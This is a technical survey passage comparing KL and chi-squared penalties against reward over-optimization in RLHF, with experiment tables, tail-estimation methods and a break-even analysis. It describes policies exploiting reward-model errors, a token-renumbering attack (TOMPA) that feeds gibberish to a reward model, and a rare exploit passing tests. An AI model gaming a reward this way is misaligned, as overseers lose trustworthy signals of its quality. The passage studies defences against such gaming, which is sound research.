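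Two papers extend these results to other cases. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) evaluates policies by the KL-penalized objective and assumes only that the data cover the optimal policy. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) considers the KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaged under the reference policy. It shows that this penalty can be as weakly curved as the reference policy's smallest probability, so the standard argument from strong convexity would require data in inverse proportion to that probability.

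## Training experiments that compare the penalties

A few groups have trained language models with both penalties. Such experiments can measure the difference in true reward, which none of these theorems does. With Gaussian error, the exact calculation predicts that chi-squared regularization loses about a tenth of the true gain at equal KL divergence. To detect a loss that small, an experiment would need light-tailed error, equal KL divergences and little noise between runs. The published experiments mostly test whether a chi-squared penalty prevents a collapse, so they use weak penalties or extreme scores.

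Few experiments compare the penalties because KL is the default. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes KL as the regularizer in most RLHF implementations as of 2026, and notes that many alternatives appear in the literature and disappear with the next generation of models. According to *ARMOR* (2026), researchers training models on tasks with checkable answers have tried other divergences mainly to keep answers diverse, not to prevent over-optimization.

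Four experiments on language models bear on the question:

| Experiment | Starting model | Training signal | Judge of true reward | Held equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, summaries | Pythia-1b | Human comparisons | GPT-4o | $\beta$ and training time |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, chatbot | Pythia-1.4B | Reward model, 70 million parameters | Reward model, 8 billion parameters | Nothing; each penalty tuned |
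| Zhang and colleagues, stretched scores | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reward model, 0.5 billion parameters | Reward model, 1.7 billion parameters | $\beta=1$ |
| Zhang and colleagues, token attack | Qwen3-1.7B | Reward model, 8 billion parameters | A separate OpenAssistant reward model | $\beta=1$ |

### Summaries with a shared coefficient

Huang and colleagues compared chi-squared preference optimization with DPO, its KL counterpart, on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and short summaries. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same learning rate. GPT-4o judged the resulting summaries against a baseline. These are the win rates at the end of training, with standard errors over three seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers):

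| $\beta$ | Epochs | Chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The first row uses a common setting for DPO, one epoch (a single pass through the data). The methods differ by 0.7 points there, with a standard error of about 2.5. This is no evidence that the chi-squared penalty lowers the win rate, but a drop of the predicted size would be too small to detect. If the untrained model would win half the time, DPO gained 5.8 points. A tenth of that gain is 0.6 points, and an 80% chance of detecting a drop that small at this noise level would take roughly 400 runs of each method.

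In the other rows, the chi-squared method has the higher win rate, by 10 points after four epochs at $\beta=0.05$ and by much more at $\beta=0.005$. It can still over-optimize, though. At $\beta=0.05$, its win rate fell from 56.5% after one epoch to 48.0% after four.

Every row compares the methods at the same $\beta$, so their KL divergences differ. The chi-squared method penalizes the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence, so its penalty is stronger at every policy than the KL penalty alone. Close to the reference policy it is twice as strong, which halves the gain and cuts the KL divergence to a quarter. In the KL curves that Huang and colleagues recorded, their method did stay much closer to the reference policy at the same $\beta$. DPO at $\beta=0.1$ would have been a better match for the chi-squared method at 0.05, but the table covers only two coefficients.

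After one epoch, the chi-squared method had matched DPO's win rate with less KL divergence, which is the opposite of the Gaussian prediction. This is only weak evidence about efficiency, because DPO's win rate had peaked at around half an epoch, and an earlier DPO model may have had both a higher win rate and lower KL divergence. The decline in DPO's win rate after that peak also rules out independent Gaussian error as a description of these runs.

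### A chatbot with each penalty tuned

Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the two penalties separately. Their starting model had learned from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions and answers, and they trained it further with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They ran nine coefficients for each penalty, with five seeds each. The reference policy has a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty lowers it to 9.16. The medians and standard deviations across seeds were:

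| Coefficient | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 ± 0.68 | 8.80 ± 2.24 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 ± 3.27 | 9.48 ± 1.02 |
| 0.0008 | **16.94 ± 0.07** | 8.84 ± 0.42 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 ± 0.08 | 14.22 ± 2.81 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 ± 0.11 | 12.73 ± 2.75 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 ± 0.11 | **16.81 ± 0.27** |
| 0.08 | 16.43 ± 0.07 | 16.52 ± 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 ± 0.10 | 16.33 ± 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 ± 0.10 | 16.25 ± 0.13 |

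At its best coefficient, the chi-squared penalty has a true gain of 0.57, against 0.44 for KL, but the difference is no larger than its standard error. There is stronger evidence that chi-squared is more reliable. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with those of the reference policy, the median win rates were 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. The five chi-squared runs ranged from 52.0% to 54.0%, while the KL runs ranged from 11.9% to 53.8% because one of them collapsed.

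At equal coefficients, KL does better from 0.025 upwards. At 0.025, the KL gain is 0.44 and the chi-squared gain is 0.22, but at 0.0025 and 0.0008 the chi-squared gain is larger than the best KL gain. Someone who switched from KL to chi-squared at 0.025 without retuning would therefore wrongly conclude that chi-squared regularization halves the gain. A very strong penalty should leave the reference policy almost unchanged, yet in the last two rows both penalties end below 16.37. Training itself seems to lower the reward by up to 0.24, which is over 40% of the best gain in the table.

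It's also doubtful that the "KL" runs had exponential tilting as their optimum. For each sampled answer, Laidlaw and colleagues added one of these terms to the training loss, with $\lambda$ as the coefficient:

$$\text{KL: }\ \lambda\Big(\log w+\frac1w-1\Big),\qquad \text{chi-squared: }\ \lambda\Big(w+\frac1w-2\Big).$$

Averaged over the new policy these terms equal the two divergences, since the average of $1/w$ is 1. Their gradients are another matter. Differentiating the term for each sampled answer leaves out the policy's influence on which answers get sampled. For KL, the average gradient without the factor $\lambda$ is

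$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\Big(1-\frac1w\Big)\nabla\log\pi\Big]=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\nabla\log\pi]=\nabla D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

This is the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is averaged under the reference policy. The same calculation for the chi-squared term gives the gradient of $\tfrac12\chi^2+D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$.

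If the software differentiated the terms as written, the KL runs therefore had very little protection against rare outputs. If a policy gives 1% of its probability to a single output and otherwise follows the reference policy, its reversed KL divergence is at most about 0.01 nats, however rare that output was under the reference policy. The usual KL divergence grows as the output gets rarer, from 0.08 nats at a reference probability of one in a million to 0.22 at one in a trillion. The collapses at low coefficients would then make an ordinary KL penalty look weaker than it is. The chi-squared runs would have had the same reversed KL penalty plus half the chi-squared divergence, which is consistent with their lower scores at high coefficients.

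### Tasks where chi-squared did worse

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained agents on four tasks without language: controlling cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and watering tomatoes in a small grid. The penalty compared the policies' action probabilities, the states they visited, or the combinations of state and action. Together with the chatbot this makes 13 comparisons at the best coefficients, and chi-squared had the higher median in eight. It won on all four tasks when the penalty covered combinations of state and action. KL won these five:

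| Task | Penalty on | Chi-squared | KL | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | States | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −2.28 |
| Pandemic | States | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −12.26 |
| Pandemic | Actions | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −12.26 |
| Insulin (thousands) | Actions | −74.8 ± 11.8 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | −72.6 |
| Tomatoes | Actions | 6.24 ± 0.09 | 6.33 ± 0.11 | 5.86 |

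Chi-squared does worse than KL most clearly on the traffic task. The very large spread for KL means that at least one run failed badly, but the next higher KL coefficient gave a steadier −1.47 ± 0.20, an improvement of 0.81 over the reference policy, compared with 0.10 for chi-squared. On the pandemic task, the chi-squared penalty on states achieved 22% less improvement than KL. This gap is under two standard errors, and luck was more likely to help KL's result because KL was tested with 14 coefficients and chi-squared with 7.

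These losses can't be attributed to light-tailed error. Without a penalty, the true reward in traffic fell from −2.28 to −57.4 thousand because cars learned to block the on-ramp. Part of the loss may come from estimating the divergence. For penalties on states, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to estimate $\log w$, and the chi-squared penalty exponentiates its output, which magnifies any mistake. They had to clip this term to keep training from ending in numerical errors, and to drop the most extreme 1% of values at each end when averaging. A KL penalty uses the logarithm directly, so noise in the estimate affects it less.

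Liu and colleagues later trained agents in five environments with a penalty derived from the worst reward consistent with a given correlation. They report better worst-case returns than the earlier chi-squared method, and higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations. Their method is a modified chi-squared penalty, so these results don't show how either version would compare with KL.

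### Stretching the scores

Zhang and colleagues varied the tail of the score deliberately. They used Rényi divergences, a family indexed by an order, in which order 1 is the KL divergence and order 2 is $\log(1+\chi^2)$. Maximizing the score minus $\beta$ times the order-2 divergence again leads to linear reweighting:

$$w=\frac{1+\chi^2}{2\beta}\,\max(U-\tau,\,0).$$

The effective coefficient is $2\beta/(1+\chi^2)$, so it falls as the policy moves away from the reference.

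The proxy reward model was trained on hh-rlhf, a public set of human comparisons, and a stronger model, Skywork-Reward-V2, supplied the "gold" scores. Training used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt, here four, and reinforces those that score well relative to the others. Before training, the proxy scores were rescaled and their absolute values raised to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10, keeping the sign. Power 8 turns scores of 1 and 2 into 1 and 256, which preserves the ranking of answers but makes the tail much heavier. The runs covered orders 1 to 10 and lasted up to 1,500 steps, with an evaluation on 128 prompts every 10 steps.

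For powers above 1, the gold reward under the KL penalty rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. Under penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and levelled off.

The runs with power 1 are the closest to a light-tailed control. Zhang and colleagues plot them in separate panels, with reward against divergence in one and gold reward against proxy reward in another. They describe a collapse under KL only for the higher powers. For power 1 they give no numerical comparison and claim no advantage for KL.

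A plot of gold reward against proxy reward couldn't show the predicted loss. With independent Gaussian error, true gain is the same fraction of proxy gain under every penalty, so the curves for all orders would be the same straight line. A plot of gold reward against divergence could show the loss, but only if the axis is KL divergence for every order. The Rényi divergence of a given policy increases with the order. For a tilted Gaussian, it equals the order times the KL divergence, so a policy at 0.5 nats of KL would be plotted at 5 nats on an order-10 axis.

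Using the same $\beta$ for both penalties also makes the comparison harder to interpret. For Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1, the exact optimum at $\beta=1$ gains 1.00 under KL and 0.66 under order 2. Their KL divergences are 0.50 and 0.26 nats, and tilting at 0.26 nats would gain 0.73. A gap in the final gold reward at power 1 would therefore mostly reflect how hard each penalty let the model optimize. The evaluations are also small. With one answer for each of 128 prompts, the difference between two policies has a standard error of about 0.125 standard deviations of true value, which is about the size of the gap predicted at one nat when error makes up a fifth of the score's variance.

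The stretched runs don't reproduce the theoretical comparison closely either. Suppose a policy keeps only the reference answers with an original score above 2, which is 2.3% of them if scores are Gaussian. Its divergence is 3.8 at every order, because all the answers it keeps have the same density ratio. With power 8, each of those answers has a score above 256. At $\beta=1$ such rewards far exceed the penalty at every order, so the exact optimum can't explain why the higher orders were stable. Standard GRPO also divides scores by their standard deviation within the group, so with four answers no normalized score can be more than 1.73 above the group's average. If the runs kept this step, the stretching mainly changed how much of the reward signal went to the single best or worst answer in each group. The stability at higher orders may still be real and useful, but it would come from the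 training process.

In another set of runs, Zhang and colleagues added heavy-tailed noise from a Weibull distribution to the scores and used orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Gold reward again rose and levelled off. They say that KL was unstable under both ways of making the tail heavy, but their results for added noise include no KL run (order 1). The noise also leaves each answer's average score unchanged, so a policy has no consistent error to exploit.

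### An attack on the reward model

Reward models give some gibberish very high scores, and the token attack, called TOMPA, exploits this real weakness. A language model handles text as numbered pieces called tokens, and two models usually number them differently. TOMPA passes the policy's token numbers straight to the reward model, which uses its own numbering, so the policy's ordinary text can reach the reward model as gibberish. The reward model doesn't see the prompt.

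Zhang and colleagues trained the policy on 5,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with eight answers per prompt. Under the KL penalty, the attacked score kept rising with divergence while the gold reward rose and then fell. Under the penalties of orders 2 and 4, the two rose together and the gold reward levelled off. The scores under KL also had a heavier upper tail.

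This is evidence that higher orders protect against a reward model's real mistakes, though again at $\beta=1$ for every order. The experiment doesn't show how much true reward that protection gives up when errors are mild, because the attack looks for extreme scores that nobody would consider deserved. The gold reward also doesn't measure whether the policy answered the question, because the judge scores the response without the prompt, after converting its token numbers into text using the attacked model's numbering.

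### Reward models as judges

Three of the four language experiments use a second reward model in place of true reward, and such a model also makes mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues chose not to train a chatbot directly on their second reward model, which has 8 billion parameters, because they found that enough optimization could exploit it.

For measuring the light-tailed loss, this matters less than it seems. Let $G$ be the judge's score. If $G$ and the proxy $U$ are jointly Gaussian, then under either penalty

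$$\text{gain in }G=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(U,G)}{\sigma_U^2}\times\text{gain in }U.$$

Mistakes that the judge shares with the proxy change the fraction equally for both penalties, so the measured gains may be too high or too low, but their ratio is still correct. If linear reweighting gains 10% less true reward than tilting, it also gains 10% less by the judge's score.

This safeguard fails for answers with extreme scores. If both models overrate the same rare answer, the error counts as true reward and makes the KL penalty look better than it is. If the judge underrates an excellent but unusual answer, the chi-squared penalty looks better than it is. Human ratings of the highest-scoring answers would settle such cases, but none of the three experiments reports any.

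### A direct test of the Gaussian prediction

No experiment described here uses a known Gaussian error, tunes both penalties and compares true reward at equal KL divergence. An experimenter could do part of this without training anything:

1. Draw 10,000 answers to each of several hundred prompts from the reference model.
2. Score them with a large reward model and define that score as the true value $V$.
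3. Add an independent Gaussian error with a quarter of the variance of $V$.
4. Compute the weights for tilting and for linear reweighting, choose coefficients that give the same KL divergence, and compare the weighted averages of $V$.

The number of answers drawn, $N$, limits how far reweighting can go, because it leaves an effective number of only about $N/(1+\chi^2)$. For Gaussian scores under tilting, 10,000 answers shrink to about 1,350 at one nat, 180 at two nats and 3 at four nats. Up to about two nats, the method would show whether real values of $V$ are close enough to Gaussian for the predicted loss to appear. If quality saturates at the top, linear reweighting could do better than tilting even with perfectly Gaussian error.

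In a training run, the error has to depend on something the network can detect. A network almost never sees the same long answer twice, so it can't learn a random number attached to each answer. That noise would average out over training, leaving no error for either penalty to guard against. One suitable error is a random weighted sum of many internal features of a frozen language model, after removing the part that predicts $V$. Such sums are often close to Gaussian, and the experimenter can check the tail and any remaining dependence on $V$ before training.

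The next step is to train with each penalty at several coefficients, measure the KL divergence of every final policy in the same way, and interpolate the results to a common KL divergence. When error makes up a fifth of the score's variance, the predicted gap at 0.98 nats is 0.13 standard deviations of $V$. About 3,000 scored answers per policy would reduce the sampling error to a fifth of that gap. An earlier comparison by Gao and colleagues of training with and without a KL penalty suggests that the gap may be smaller in training than at the exact optimum.

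Variation between seeds is the main reason a comparison needs many runs. In the chatbot runs of Laidlaw and colleagues, the standard deviation across seeds at the best coefficient was 0.27 under KL and 0.07 under chi-squared. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 300 runs per penalty to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of one tenth of the KL gain. If the KL runs were as consistent as the chi-squared runs, it would need about 40 per penalty.

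## How heavy the tails of reward models are

Scoring a large sample of outputs takes far less compute than hundreds of training runs, and it can show whether a reward model ever gives extreme scores. Several groups have done this since 2024 and mostly found light tails on ordinary text. But any sample contains few of the highest-scoring outputs, which are the ones optimization makes more likely.

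### Judging a tail from a sample

A normal probability plot compares each sorted score with the value expected at that rank in a Gaussian sample of the same size. An exponential probability plot does the same with an exponential sample, usually for the upper half of the scores. If the points fall on a straight line, the scores fit the comparison distribution.

The Hill estimator uses only the top $k$ scores. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest as $s_{(1)}\ge s_{(2)}\ge\dots$, it is

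$$\hat\xi_k=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{s_{(i)}}{s_{(k+1)}}.$$

For a Pareto tail with exponent $a$ it estimates $1/a$, with a standard error of about $\hat\xi_k/\sqrt k$.

The empirical moment generating function is the average of $e^{ts}$ over the sample. At $t=1/\beta$ it estimates $Z$, the exponential-tilting normalizer that a KL penalty depends on.

| Tool | Light tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
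| Normal plot | Straight if Gaussian; an exponential tail curves upwards | Right end curves upwards |
| Exponential plot | Straight, or bending downwards | Ever steeper |
| Hill estimator as $k$ falls | Drifts towards zero | Settles near $1/a$ if the tail is Pareto |
| Moment generating function, standardized scores | Close to $e^{t^2/2}$ if Gaussian | Grows much faster, because of a few scores |

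Very heavy tails are easy to spot. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) compares 10,000 draws from a Gaussian with 10,000 from a Lomax distribution (a Pareto distribution shifted to start at zero). The Gaussian values span less than 10, while the largest Lomax values are around 400.

The Hill estimator can be misleading for milder heavy tails. Scores with $P(U>x)=e^{-\sqrt x}$ are heavy-tailed, but their Hill estimate drifts to zero, as it does for a light tail. At the top 0.1% of scores, the estimate is 0.26, almost the same as for a Pareto tail with exponent 4. In a sample of 30,000, the top 0.1% is only 30 scores, and the standard error is about 0.05. The estimate also depends on the zero point of the scale, which is arbitrary for a reward model. Adding 10 to every standard Gaussian score lowers the estimate at the top 0.1% from 0.08 to 0.02.

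Sample estimates of the moment generating function become unreliable as $t$ grows. The relative variance of the estimate from $n$ scores is $\chi^2/n$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the tilted policy at $\beta=1/t$. With 16,000 Gaussian scores, the relative standard error is 6% at $t=2$ and 71% at $t=3$. For a heavy tail, the true value is infinite at every positive $t$, but the estimate from any sample is finite.

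No tool can measure outputs that the sample doesn't contain. If a type of output never appears in 16,000 draws, its probability could still be as high as one in 5,300, at 95% confidence. The one-in-a-million output with a score of 20, which took 5.4% of the probability under tilting in the earlier example, would be missing from 98% of such samples. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for best-of-$n$ selection, no finite set of answers can guarantee that true value keeps rising for larger $n$. In its simulations with Student-$t$ errors of 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, true value peaked and fell before $n=512$. With 30 degrees of freedom, the errors are still heavy-tailed, but true value was still rising at $n=512$.

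### Random text, ordinary text and an adversarial search

Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models in 2024, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha:

| Reward model | Scored text | Shape of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens | Approximately normal |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens | Heavier than normal, otherwise ambiguous |
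| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 outputs of Llama 7B-chat, up to 133 tokens | Approximately normal, skewed to the left |

For Starling on Llama's outputs, the exponential plot bent downwards and the Hill estimate never settled, as expected for a light tail.

The result for Starling on random tokens is harder to interpret. An outlier on the exponential plot could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range but fluctuated elsewhere. A Pareto tail with exponent 5 gives 0.20, but so does an exponential tail at the top 1.6% of scores. Kwa and colleagues lean towards a light tail because Llama 7B-chat is a more reasonable reference policy than random tokens. If the tail were Pareto with exponent 5, only the KL objective would lack an optimum.

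Because random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an optimizer first developed to find prompts that defeat a model's safety training. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produces this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama has a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, but its average score is only 0.019 higher than Llama's. (The paper gives 0.0257, which doesn't match the terms in its own calculation.) If scores were Gaussian, keeping only the best 1.6 outputs in a million would give the same KL divergence and raise the average by 4.9 standard deviations.

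Tilting would therefore leave this sequence with a negligible probability at any usual coefficient. At $\beta=0.05$, its score would have to be at least 67 above average for its probability to reach 1%. A high score is a problem for a KL-penalized policy only if the reference policy makes the output likely enough.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that the models' scores are consistent with light tails, and they call this a strong indication that the errors are light-tailed too. They add that they could not search all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and that future reward sources may have heavy-tailed errors.

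### Newer reward models on ordinary outputs

Later measurements on ordinary outputs mostly agree. Zhang and colleagues write that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. *BEACON* (2025) reports roughly normal scores from a Nemotron reward model. For some questions, a few answers scored far below the rest, but these outliers were in the lower tail.

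*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines the upper tail of the scores that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave to text a small Llama model generated on competition mathematics problems. The full distributions were skewed and had several peaks, but the top 20% of scores followed a Gaussian curve in all nine additional cases. The paper also reports near-perfect $R^2$ values on its probability plots, but these are weak support because any two sorted lists correlate strongly. The top 20% is also still far from the extremes that strong optimization reaches.

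Tails need to be measured within each prompt, because a policy can't choose its prompts. In *BEACON*'s data, the mean and variance of scores differ between questions. Pooling Gaussian scores with different variances can produce a heavy tail that no single prompt has; a Student-$t$ distribution is such a mixture.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, did estimate tails prompt by prompt, for 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each, and found a range from light to heavy. They use these words differently, however. Their scores lie between 0 and 1, and they model the gap between a score $r$ and the maximum:

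$$P(1-r\le u)\approx u^{1/\kappa}.$$

Hsu and colleagues call a tail heavy if $\kappa$ is large, meaning that many responses score near the maximum and there are no rare extremes. If $\kappa$ is small, high scores are rare and $P(r>x)=(1-x)^{1/\kappa}$ is close to $e^{-x/\kappa}$. That is an exponential tail up to the maximum, the borderline case for a KL penalty. The variety they report is therefore not evidence that some prompts have heavy tails in the sense used here. With 1,024 responses, their default estimator uses the top 32 scores, so each estimate has a standard error of about 18%. They warn that the estimates are noisy with fewer than 50 responses and can go wrong when the scores have several peaks.

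### Extreme scores found by optimization

TOMPA, the token attack described earlier, targets the same Skywork model whose upper tail looked Gaussian on mathematics problems. It trains the policy itself, so high-scoring patterns become more likely as training proceeds. The adversarial search of 2024 instead ended at a sequence that the reference policy would essentially never write.

Zhang and colleagues judged how heavy the resulting tails were mainly by the moment generating function. Under a KL penalty, this function grew faster than that of a standard normal variable. The excess was smaller with the order-2 penalty, which is related to chi-squared, and smaller still with order 4. They conclude that exploiting a reward model can create heavy tails even if nobody has altered the scores.

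But these plots describe scores under the trained policies, while the theorems on heavy tails concern the reference policy. Part of the difference also comes from the penalties themselves. If the reference tail falls like $e^{-s}$, tilting at $\beta=2$ makes it fall like $e^{-s/2}$, whereas the linear rule only multiplies it by a factor proportional to $s$. The tail would therefore be heavier under KL even if the attack had found no unusual outputs. A higher average can also make a tail look heavier. A Gaussian score with mean $a>0$ has the moment generating function $e^{at+t^2/2}$, which exceeds the standard normal benchmark at every positive $t$ although its tail is no heavier. The attack does show that a Gaussian-looking sample of ordinary answers gives no assurance about what training will find.

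Zhang and colleagues report that artificially stretching the scores, by raising them to the eighth power, increased the moment generating function at $t=-0.4$ from 1.80 to about 5.8 million. This figure is not evidence about the upper tail either, because a negative $t$ gives the most weight to the lowest scores.

The format of the input can change which answers a reward model scores highest. Gui and colleagues used a Tulu-3 8B reward model to choose among 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the input contained both the question and the answer, correctness did not reliably decline as the number of answers grew. When it contained only the answer, correctness peaked at the best of 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at the best of 256. Correctness also did not reliably decline when they removed the question but kept the usual chat format, so the missing question can't fully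 explain the drop.

### Score, error and true value

All of these plots show the tail of $U$, the score. The error $X=U-V$ can exceed $x$ only if the score exceeds $x/2$ or the true value is below $-x/2$. Hence

$$P(X>x)\le P(U>x/2)+P(V<-x/2).$$

If the score $U$ has a light upper tail and the true value $V$ has a light lower tail, then the error $X$ has a light upper tail. This holds whether or not $V$ and $X$ are independent, and it supports Kwa and colleagues' inference. They note the exception, in which $U$ is light-tailed while $V$ and $X$ are both heavy-tailed, but don't expect it in practice.

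It is easy to construct a case where the scores are light-tailed but the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose a few programs contain hidden flaws that cause enormous damage, and the reward model misses the flaws. Let $G$ be a Gaussian quality that the model measures correctly and $P$ a Pareto-distributed loss that it misses. Then the score $U=G$ is Gaussian, the true reward is $V=G-P$, and the error $X=P$ is heavy-tailed. If $P$ is independent of $G$, neither regularizer makes the flawed programs more or less common, because both compute their weights from the score alone.

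A heavy tail in $U$ is just as ambiguous, as in the earlier example where the Pareto term could be either value or error. For tasks graded right or wrong, even knowing that the error is heavy-tailed doesn't settle the matter. The true value is then 0 or 1, so a heavy-tailed score must have a heavy-tailed error. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that such an error can be harmless if correct answers dominate the highest scores. With $p$ for the overall share of correct answers and $f_c$ and $f_w$ for the score densities of correct and wrong ones, the odds that an answer with score $s$ is correct are

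$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{f_c(s)}{f_w(s)}.$$

If half the answers are correct ($p=\tfrac12$) and scores follow Pareto distributions with exponent 3 for correct answers and 4 for wrong ones, then 98.7% of answers with a score of 100 are correct. Swapping the exponents reduces this to 1.3% without changing the overall distribution of scores.

Light-tailed rewards can mislead in the same way. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Suppose correct and wrong answers are equally common and their scores are Gaussian, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.2 for wrong ones. Exponential tilting raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 76% at 3.0 nats, but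 further optimization lowers it, back to 50% at 12.6 nats. With linear reweighting, the share reaches 78% at the best coefficient and then also falls.

### Labels for the highest-scoring outputs

We can see the tail of the error if we have independent labels of true value. When answers are simply right or wrong, all wrong answers have the same true value, so any differences among their scores are entirely error. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above $x$ against $x$. The curve keeps getting steeper for Gaussian error, approaches a downward-sloping straight line for exponential error, and flattens for heavy-tailed error.

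They also compared the share of correct answers in the top-scoring eighth with the share among all answers. Their public data covered 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models. The top eighth had a smaller share of correct answers in 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all of them in code generation. One of the six involved Starling-7B, apparently the model that looked light-tailed in 2024. Choosing programs by its score lowered correctness by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing at random.

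Predictors that used labels were also far better at identifying where a limit on the number of samples would help on held-out data. Gui and colleagues measured the chance that a predictor ranks a case where the limit helps above one where it doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The labelled top scores reached 0.983, and ordinary ranking accuracy, which needs labels but not specifically for the top scores, reached 0.972. The spread of the score tail, which needs no labels, reached 0.355, with a confidence interval that includes 0.5.

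The labelled outputs should score as highly as the ones training will favour. If scores are Gaussian, tilting the reference policy to a KL divergence of 4 nats raises the average score by 2.83 standard deviations, and only one reference output in 430 scores that high. Finding 100 such outputs takes about 43,000 samples, and labelling them estimates the share that are correct with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Drawing from partly trained policies takes fewer samples because high scores are already common there.

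Gold scores can also show the tail of the true value, at least as another reward model measures it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* plots them for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. All four distributions are skewed left, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22, which would fit answers whose quality levels off near the top. If chat answers in general follow this pattern, an extreme proxy score is more likely to be a mistake than a sign of extraordinary quality. Four prompts are too few to establish this pattern for chat answers in general, and the gold model makes errors too.

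### Bounded scores

Bounding the score rules out a heavy tail in the strict sense but doesn't remove the problem, because tilting depends only on the ratio of scores to $\beta$. The earlier output with a score of 100,000 at $\beta=10{,}000$ gets the same 2.2% of the probability if its score is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1.

As with the capped Pareto score earlier, a rare top-scoring output gets most of the probability once $\beta$ falls below a critical value. For an output that scores 1 above the rest and has a reference probability of one in a million, that value is about $1/\log(10^6)\approx0.072$. At $\beta=0.05$ the output gets 99.8% of the probability, while the linear rule multiplies its probability by at most 21. A pass-or-fail reward can therefore behave like a heavy-tailed one if a rare exploit passes the tests on a problem the model otherwise almost never solves.

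Whether training gets that far depends on what the policy samples. A run with 5,000 prompts and eight answers to each draws 40,000 answers. If the policy didn't change, an output with a probability of one in a million on every prompt would have only a 4% chance of appearing. But training can make that output more likely by reinforcing similar outputs whose scores are slightly raised, and this effect can't be detected in a sample from the reference policy.

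## Choosing a regularizer when the error tail is unknown

A sample from the reference policy can't rule out rare exploits, so a designer has to choose a regularizer without knowing how heavy the error's tail is. At equal KL divergence, linear reweighting loses about a tenth of the true gain relative to tilting if the error is light-tailed, and can lose far more if the true value is heavy-tailed. If the error is heavy-tailed, however, linear reweighting can do much better than tilting.

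### A break-even probability

The arithmetic here is illustrative. Take the true gain from tilting with light-tailed error as one unit, and hold the KL divergence equal throughout:

| Case | Tilting | Linear reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed error | 1 | 0.9 |
| Heavy-tailed error | 0 | $s$ |
| Heavy-tailed true value | $h+D$ | $h$ |

Suppose for now that the true value has a light tail, and let $q$ be the chance that the error is heavy-tailed. Linear reweighting has the higher expected gain when $0.9(1-q)+sq>1-q$, which means

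$$q>\frac{0.1}{0.1+s}.$$

If linear reweighting keeps half of the gain under heavy-tailed error ($s=0.5$), the break-even chance is about 17%. That chance falls to 10% if it keeps 90% of the gain, and rises to 50% if it keeps 10%.

The zero for tilting is the outcome that Kwa and colleagues consider likely when training holds the KL divergence at a target, but tilting can do better. In the earlier example with one output in a million scoring 20, tilting had a true gain of 0.53 when that score was a mistake, compared with 1.17 if the output hadn't existed. Linear reweighting had a true gain of 1.05 in both cases. These figures give a break-even chance of 19%, close to the 17% from the invented figures.

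Now let $r$ be the chance that the true value is heavy-tailed. Linear reweighting is better on average when

$$q>\frac{0.1+r(D-0.1)}{0.1+s}.$$

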